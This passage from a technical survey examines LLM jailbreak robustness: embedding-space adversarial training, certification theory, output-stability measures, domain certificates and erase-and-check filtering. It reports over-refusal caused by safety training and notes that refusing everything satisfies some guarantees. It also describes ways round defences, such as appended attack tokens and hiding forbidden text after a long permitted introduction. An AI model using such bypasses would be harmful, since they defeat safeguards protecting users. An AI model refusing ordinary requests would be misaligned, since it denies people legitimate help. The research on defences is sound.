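| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The embedding changes seem to have caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated a variant of the training on Gemma and Phi without these changes, the success rate of the added-text attack moved by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. With the changes, the same variant lowered the success rate by 52.5 points for Gemma and 25 for Phi.

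They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under the added-text attack, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four data points, and all of them were versions of Gemma.

Protection against rewriting was much less reliable, improving greatly for Zephyr, slightly for Mistral and not at all for Phi. A rewrite can change every token and the length of the request, so it usually lies far outside the balls used in training. Training inside the balls may still help against rewrites, but there's no particular reason to expect it to.

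The training also made some models refuse too many harmless requests. Phi's answer rate on harmless requests worded like harmful ones fell from 97.5% to 65%. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the embedding changes, they could still break every model. None of the results is a certificate of robustness, even for embedding vectors, because the training only searches for changes that break the model and doesn't prove that none remain.

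### A theory for linear transformers

It isn't obvious why training on vectors that match no text should help against attacks that use text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) proved a bound for a much simpler model, a linear transformer, which has attention without the softmax. Its input is a regression problem rather than language, given as $N$ solved examples followed by a new case to solve. Each example pairs a vector $x_i$ with the number $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and the model has to infer the pattern from them.

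The model first multiplies each $x_i$ by an embedding matrix. In training, an attacker moves each embedded example by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each before the model embeds them. Fu and Wang show that the expected error under this second attack satisfies

$$R \le O\!\left(\left(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right) \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

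where $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, meaning the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest.

For a fixed matrix, training with a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound. With two singular values of 1, the fraction falls from 2 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 1 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Uneven singular values raise the bound. With values of 2 and 0.5, the fraction at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about 15.

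Fu and Wang overstate what the bound shows when they conclude that it clearly explains why embedding training works, because a falling upper bound does not prove that the error falls. In their formula for the trained model, with the matrix held fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero for every input as $\varepsilon$ grows. The error of a model that always predicts zero is part of the $O(1)$ term, so the bound keeps falling as the prediction depends less on the input.

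The matrix is also learned during training. Doubling all its singular values has the same effect on the fraction as halving $\varepsilon$. Training could therefore weaken the attack it uses by stretching the embeddings, much as it can lower a model's volatility by stretching a layer.

The larger gap is between the theorem's setting, where the attacker can move an input by any small amount, and text. Fu and Wang compare the inputs to tokens written as one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so this distance is again the discrete metric, multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. If $\rho$ is below $\sqrt{2}$, the attacker can't replace any token; otherwise, every replacement is possible. The proof also assumes normally distributed data, a simplified training loss and a particular form of starting parameters.

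Fu and Wang tested one practical implication on six real models by adding a penalty for uneven singular values to the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, with mixed results. For Llama 2, the success rate of one attack fell from 23.6% to 15.6%, while a score for the quality of ordinary answers fell only from 67.5% to 65.8%. For Llama 3.1, the quality score fell from 45.7% to 29.7% without a consistent gain in resistance to attacks. They weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

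### Does internal distance follow meaning?

A ball in a model's representation space would be a better substitute for a set of paraphrases if distances there reflected meaning. Casadio and colleagues found that how similar a paraphrase appears to the original depends on the encoder. They counted the two as similar if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeded 0.6. Of the same 12,223 paraphrases of robot questions, 67% passed with one encoder, 79% with another and 82% with a third.

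Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied whether a model's representations separate true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unfamiliar. They altered statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true from false using the last token's representation. They measured a probe's success by the probability that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

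For simple statements in their original wording, this probability was at least 0.96 with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It fell as the wording became less predictable to the model. The same pattern appeared across ten models from four families, with the steepest decline in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and an almost flat one in a four-billion-parameter Gemma. The decline was about the same for questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test as for the rest.

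Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements. If a typo moved every representation by the same vector, a new probe would separate true from false statements as well as before. The new probes did worse, so the alterations must move different statements in different ways. Negation, however, hardly affected the separation, even though it reversed which statements were true.

This evidence about distance is indirect, because Haller and colleagues measured how well a probe can separate two groups, not how far apart a statement and its paraphrase are. Some alterations were artificial, and heavy typos may remove information that a human reader would also need. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that texts with the same meaning have nearby representations. Computing the selective gap from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* at each layer would be a more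 direct test.

### The missing bound between text and vectors

Let $E(x)$ be the vector for a text $x$, and $N(x)$ its set of permitted changes. A proof for a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $E(x)$ becomes a proof about text if

$$\|E(x') - E(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x' \in N(x).$$

This step follows directly from the definition of a ball, but the difficulty is checking the condition. For word substitutions, a program can look up the distances for each word separately, and the proof then covers all the combinations. For whole-sentence paraphrases, the program would have to run the encoder on every $x'$. It could then run the classifier on each result, which would make the ball unnecessary.

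Researchers have observed that robustness from training in embedding space carries over to text attacks, but they haven't proved it, and a new attack could overturn the finding. Fu and Wang's theorem doesn't prove it either, because it applies to inputs that are not text.

Closing the gap requires a bound on how far an encoder's output can move over a whole set of rewrites, without trying each one. Simple bounds of this kind are too loose to be useful because attention has large Lipschitz constants. Another option is to verify the encoder and the classifier together, starting from boxes around word vectors, but current verifiers can do this only for small transformers. People would still have to decide which rewrites belong in $N(x)$.

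## How can robustness be defined when the output is free text?

A classifier is stable if its label stays the same. Chatbots write whole answers, and it is much harder to say whether two answers mean the same thing. Suppose someone asks when a shop closes. "It shuts at six in the evening" and "Closing time: 18:00" share no words but agree. "The shop closes at six" and "The shop closes at eight" differ in only one word but conflict.

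Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, measure the robustness of a model $f$ at an input $x$ by the largest change in its output:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} d_{\text{out}}(f(x), f(x')).$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of permitted changes and $d_{\text{out}}$ is a distance between outputs. An attack gives a lower bound on $\delta^*(x)$, and a certificate gives an upper bound. For a classifier, $d_{\text{out}}$ can be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For text, Schwinn and colleagues point out that edit distance doesn't measure differences in meaning, so researchers have to rely on human judgement or on another model.

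Knowledge continuity avoids this problem by comparing losses, but it needs a correct answer for every prompt. Other approaches compare the probabilities, meanings or parts of answers. Some don't compare answers at all and instead set limits on every output.

### Comparing probability distributions

Because programs often pick tokens at random, comparing one answer with another may show a difference that has nothing to do with the prompt. It is more informative to compare the probabilities of all possible answers. Two common measures of the difference between distributions $P$ and $Q$ are the total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

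$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac12 \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|, \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". A model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one prompt, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a reworded version.

- The total variation is $\frac12(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence is $0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226$.

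Unlike total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a metric, because swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.311. It is also infinite if an answer has positive probability under $P$ but zero probability under $Q$.

Total variation is useful for safety because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of answers. If it is 0.01, rewording the prompt can raise the probability of a bad answer by at most one percentage point, whatever counts as bad. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a similar limit. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability can change by more than $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, which is 0.34 in the example, slightly above the true maximum of 0.3.

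Neither total variation nor Kullback–Leibler divergence accounts for meaning. If a model always writes "Closing time: 18:00" for one prompt and "It shuts at six in the evening" for the other, the total variation is 1, the maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance under the discrete metric, which puts any two different answers at distance 1, so it treats a paraphrase and a contradiction alike.

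Small differences in token probabilities can also add up over a long answer. Suppose a model always writes the same 200-token answer to the original prompt. After a typo in the prompt, it still picks each of those tokens with probability 0.99. The total variation for each token is only 0.01, but the chance of producing the whole answer unchanged is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. The total variation between complete answers is therefore about 0.87.

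A small change in a model's output probabilities can change its answer even when decoding always selects the most probable token. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.02, but the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

### A stability score for generated text

The 2026 thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proposes a score for models that generate text, in addition to the classifier score described earlier. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, this divergence lies between 0 and 1, and it is about 0.09 in the "yes" and "no" example. The score takes four steps to compute.

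1. Fix a reference answer of $T$ tokens, usually the one that the model writes for the original prompt $x$ when it always picks the most probable token.
2. At each position $t$, give the model the first $t-1$ tokens of the reference answer, once after $x$ and once after an altered prompt $x'$. Measure the divergence between the two next-token distributions.
3. Average the divergences over all positions to get $D_T(x,x')$.
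4. Take the largest $D_T$ over all permitted changes, subtract it from 1, and average the result over prompts.

In symbols,

$$R_{\text{stab}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \sup_{x' \in N(x)} D_T(x,x')\Big].$$

The score covers the worst case over changes to a prompt but only the average over prompts. If $D_T$ satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that $D_T(x,x')$ is at most $L$ times the edit distance between the prompts, the score for up to $r$ edits is at least $1 - Lr$. With $L = 0.05$ and two edits, it would be at least 0.9. Proving such an $L$ for a transformer would be difficult because attention is hard to bound.

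A high score doesn't guarantee that bad answers are rare. Suppose a typo in the prompt changes a 100-token answer at only one position, replacing "six" with "eight". The divergence is 1 at that position and 0 at the other 99, so $D_T$ is 0.01 and the score for this prompt is 0.99. The score is also computed only along the reference answer, so if the altered prompt leads the model to begin differently, what the model writes from there doesn't affect the score. The thesis describes deriving a rigorous bound on bad outputs from this score as an open problem.

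Its experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 20 prompts and five minor changes to each, such as an inserted word or different punctuation. The average score was 0.115, and the answer stayed exactly the same after only 5% of the changes. The model looks extremely unstable by this measure, though the low score may mostly reflect shifted wording. The model's interface didn't allow the comparison along one reference answer that the definition requires, so the experiment compared two freely written answers position by position. If one answer begins "The shop closes" and the other begins "Yes, the shop closes", all the later words are out of line.

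The score ranged from 0.005 to 0.540 across prompts. According to the thesis, the program had access to only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which tends to make the divergence too low and the score too high.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Grouping answers by meaning before comparing them keeps paraphrases from counting as changes. Semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what to answer, uses this kind of grouping. A program samples several answers to a prompt and uses a language model to check whether each one entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. For example, "It shuts at six in the evening" and "Closing time: 18:00" belong together, while "The shop closes at eight" goes into a separate group.

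The semantic entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

Entropy alone can't show whether an answer is stable. Suppose nine out of ten answers to the original prompt give six o'clock and one gives eight, while nine out of ten answers to the altered prompt give eight and one gives six. The entropy is 0.325 for both prompts, although the most common answer has changed. A robustness measure has to match groups of equivalent answers across the two prompts and compare their shares. In this example, the total variation between the two sets of shares is 0.8. Grouping answers can lower the total variation but never raise it, so any upper bound for complete answers also holds for groups.

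The groups themselves can be unreliable. Real equivalence is transitive: if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A model's judgements of entailment need not be. Take these three answers:

- A: "The shop closes at 5:50."
- B: "The shop closes around six."
- C: "The shop closes at 6:10."

The measured uncertainty can depend on the order of the answers. A judge might accept A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. Suppose the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. If B comes first, A and C both join it, so there is one group and the entropy is 0, which indicates certainty. If A comes first, B joins it but C does not, so there are two groups and the entropy is 0.637, which indicates quite high uncertainty.

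Merging all answers linked by a chain of equivalences would remove the dependence on order. But it could also group conflicting answers together, just as chains of synonyms joined "good" and "bad".

Long answers cause a different problem. Two accurate 300-word descriptions of an illness will each contain details the other leaves out, so neither entails the other. Nearly every answer then forms its own group, and the comparison again treats all differences alike.

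### Comparing parts of an answer

Long answers are easier to compare in pieces. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a response can stay similar overall while a name, a number or the conclusion changes. Their training method for summarisation looks for the part of a text that changes most.

The method splits a summary into segments at its punctuation marks and represents each segment by the average of its tokens' vectors inside the model. It does this once with the original prompt and once with an altered one. It then matches the two sets of segments by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance, and penalises the segments that moved furthest.

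The furthest segments matter because an average can hide a large change. Suppose a summary has ten segments. Nine move by 0.02, and the one with the recommended dose moves by 0.9. The average movement is 0.108, which could easily pass as harmless.

Li and colleagues apply the method while fine-tuning a model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also penalise large values in these matrices, because large values could amplify the effect of a change to the prompt. They don't offer a certificate, but they report that the models became more robust to typos, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases and remained competitive on unaltered prompts. The improvement also carried over to other datasets better than it did with methods that compare whole outputs.

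Splitting an answer at punctuation can distort its meaning. For example, "The drug is safe, except for children" becomes a misleading claim, "The drug is safe", and a fragment, "except for children". Li and colleagues suggest splitting answers into individual statements instead, and giving more weight to those with names, numbers or causal claims, but they leave this to future work.

During training, the method feeds the model the same reference summary after both prompts and measures how far the vectors for this text move. It doesn't compare the summaries the model would write itself. Like the stability score, it can therefore miss a change that makes the model's own summary depart from the reference, such as leaving out a warning.

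### Limiting what a model can write for any prompt

Some requirements don't involve a comparison. A company may want its health chatbot never to give advice on tax fraud, however the user phrases the request. If $F$ is the set of forbidden texts, the ideal guarantee would be

$$P[\text{output} \in F \mid x] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

This definition needs no distance between prompts or between answers. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker version, which they call a domain certificate, that limits the probability of each forbidden text separately.

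The VALID algorithm combines a capable language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$. The guide trains only on texts about the permitted subject and never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt can't manipulate it.

1. The main model writes an answer $y$ with $N$ tokens.
2. The program computes $L(y \mid x)$, the probability of this answer under the main model, and $G(y)$, its probability under the guide.
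3. It returns the answer if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, where $k$ is a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

The bound follows from considering a single try. The program can return $y$ only if the main model writes it, which has probability $L(y \mid x)$, and if it passes the test. If it passes, $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. If it fails, the program never returns it. In both cases, the probability of returning $y$ on this try is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Adding up the tries gives

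$$P[\text{output} = y \mid x] \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt. Like differential privacy, the method limits a ratio of probabilities, but it compares against a fixed guide instead of a neighbouring input.

For example, let $k = 3$ and $T = 1$, and take two answers of 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an answer about tax fraud a probability of 1/64, the bound is $2^{60} \times 2^{-120} = 2^{-60}$, or about $10^{-18}$. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1/4, the bound is $2^{60} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{20}$, which is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer. The bound is much weaker for short texts. For a forbidden answer of two tokens, the bound is $2^6 \times 2^{-12}$, or about 1.6%.

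Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set $k$ so that the program rejected 10% of the texts on the permitted subject. In all three tests, at least 95% of the texts on other subjects then had a bound below $10^{-10}$.

For the medical questions, the main model had eight billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. Limiting the probability of every forbidden text in the test set to $10^{-5}$ meant rejecting 15% of the permitted answers. On a standard set of medical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$. A question counted towards the score only if the main model chose the right option and the test accepted a written version of the correct answer.

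The method also takes extra computation, since someone has to train the guide and run it on every answer, and the main model may have to write up to $T$ answers.

### What the domain certificate leaves open

A user can phrase the same forbidden advice in a huge number of ways, and the certificate limits the probability of each one separately. If there are $10^{12}$ versions, each with a probability of at most $10^{-10}$, the limits add up to 100, which doesn't restrict the total probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the total, so they check the certificate on a finite set of forbidden texts.

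This affects their example of how to choose $\varepsilon$. They recommend $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one response from the forbidden test set per year. This works for a single forbidden text, which would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. For a set of 1,000 texts, the same certificate allows an average of up to 315 forbidden responses a year.

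A small change to the algorithm would give a bound on the total. If the test used a fixed limit $2^K$ instead of $2^{kN}$, adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts would give

$$P[\text{output} \in F \mid x] \le T \cdot 2^K \cdot G(F),$$

where $G(F)$ is the probability that the guide itself writes something forbidden. One could estimate this by sampling from the guide, without searching for attacks. If three million samples contained no forbidden text, $G(F)$ would be below about $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. With $K = 10$ and $T = 1$, the total would then be at most about 0.1% for every prompt.

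However, a fixed limit rejects long answers. If the main model gives each token twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio doubles with every token, and no answer longer than ten tokens passes. Emde and colleagues therefore let the limit grow with the answer's length.

But a limit that grows with length lets an attacker hide forbidden text in a long permitted answer. In the example with $k = 3$, an answer with 60 medical tokens followed by 20 about tax fraud has a bound of $2^{240} \times 2^{-120} \times 2^{-120} = 1$, so the certificate no longer restricts it. If the main model gives each token a probability of 1/2, the answer also passes the test. The attacker could therefore ask for a long medical introduction first.

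Errors also occur because the guide does not use the prompt. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax reports, but the program may also accept it as an answer to "How often should I shower?" They add that a small guide may not distinguish sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings. The method therefore restricts the subject of an answer but does not ensure that the answer is correct or safe.

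### Checking a prompt with parts removed

One can also try to stop harmful requests before the model answers them. Many attacks add a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

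Suppose the filter labels "Write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords" as harmful. If an attacker adds 15 tokens at the end and $d$ is 20, one of the versions the program checks is the original request, so the program rejects the attacker's prompt whatever the 15 tokens are.

The guarantee covers every prompt that consists of a harmful request the filter already detects plus at most $d$ added tokens. In terms of edit distance, it allows insertions but not deletions or replacements. It doesn't cover paraphrases or harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form.

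Kumar and colleagues also adapted the method to tokens added elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a prompt of 30 tokens, the program must check 20 shortened versions to cover up to 20 tokens added at the end, 410 to cover a block of up to 20 anywhere in the prompt, and 768,211 to cover up to six tokens in arbitrary positions. With a small classifier as the filter, this last check took 28 seconds per prompt for six tokens and 0.3 seconds for two.

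The method certifies the same share of harmful prompts as the filter recognises without an attack. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The 100% was measured on 120 test prompts from the same collection as the training examples, so it may not hold for other harmful requests.

Checking more versions of a prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. For example, cutting the last words from the harmless prompt "How do I kill a frozen program?" leaves "How do I kill a", which can look harmful. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to recognise shortened safe prompts as safe. The full procedure then labelled 98% of safe prompts correctly when it removed up to 20 tokens from the end, compared with 97% for the version that used Llama 2.

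The guarantee does not cover safe prompts, so a filter that rejected everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. That is reasonable if the user writes the whole prompt, but if a chatbot reads a web page for the user, someone else could have planted text there to make the prompt look harmful.

The certificate also applies only to the filter's label for the prompt. The model can still write a harmful answer to a prompt that the filter labels safe.

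### Who decides what is harmful?

Both methods take as given the hardest part of the definition, which is deciding what text is unacceptable. Emde and colleagues need a collection of forbidden texts, and Kumar and colleagues need a filter that recognises harmful requests. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety properties of this kind have no precise definition and that this is a major obstacle to progress.

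In earlier research on images, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 and succeeded if the model then mislabeled the image. A language model is supposed to avoid "harmful" text, but people disagree about what is harmful, and the attacker can write any prompt. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful paragraph and it does, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new.

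Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack that works on the model may also work on the judge. A defence could use the same judge as a filter and block everything it labels harmful, which would earn a perfect safety score however many harmful answers the judge misses.

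They conclude that there is "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations". This is too pessimistic about what researchers can prove, since erase-and-check and the domain certificate both rest on valid proofs. The conclusion is more convincing when applied to what such proofs mean, because the theorem for erase-and-check holds for any filter, including one that recognises hardly any harmful requests.

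In a 2026 version of the paper, Rando and colleagues argue that harmful text is hard to prevent because there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and because a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. The answers together might then violate the safety property even if each one satisfies it. This is their reply to the objection that preventing harmful text should be easier than classifying images correctly, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in all contexts, while an image classifier has to give the right label in every context.

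Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and propose working on smaller, measurable problems. They recommend testing each type of harm separately instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score. For example, the developers of some models never tried to prevent them from reproducing existing text. A benchmark that treats such copying as a security failure would count this design choice as a lack of robustness. Rando and colleagues also favour precise sub-problems for scientific work, though they think demonstrating attacks on loosely defined problems is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear.

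A precise property can be much narrower than the one people care about. For example, it is easy to guarantee for every prompt that the output never contains a particular credit card number in digits, because a program can search each answer and block any that contains the number. But the model could still write the number in words or in reverse order. Adding these cases to the rule makes it more useful, but no such list can cover every way to encode the number.

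### What a guarantee for every prompt gives up

A rule that forbids certain outputs for every prompt also forbids them when the user has a good reason to ask for them. Suppose a court interpreter asks a chatbot to translate a threatening letter. The correct translation is a threat. If the chatbot's probability of writing threats is at most $10^{-5}$ for every prompt, it will almost never produce the translation, even though the request is legitimate. If 2% of legitimate requests can only be answered with forbidden text, the chatbot will fail on practically all of that 2%.

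An imprecise boundary adds to this loss. The certificates lowered the medical chatbot's score even though all the questions were on the permitted subject. The method is easier to apply to a narrow subject, because the guide can assign a low probability to everything else. A general-purpose assistant has to write about almost any subject, so its guide would need equally broad training data and would distinguish forbidden texts from permitted ones less clearly.

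A system that never answers satisfies a domain certificate, just as a constant classifier satisfies most definitions of stability. The certificate also doesn't require consistent answers. It would allow a medical chatbot to tell a patient to double a dose and, after a typo in the question, to halve it, because both answers are about medicine.
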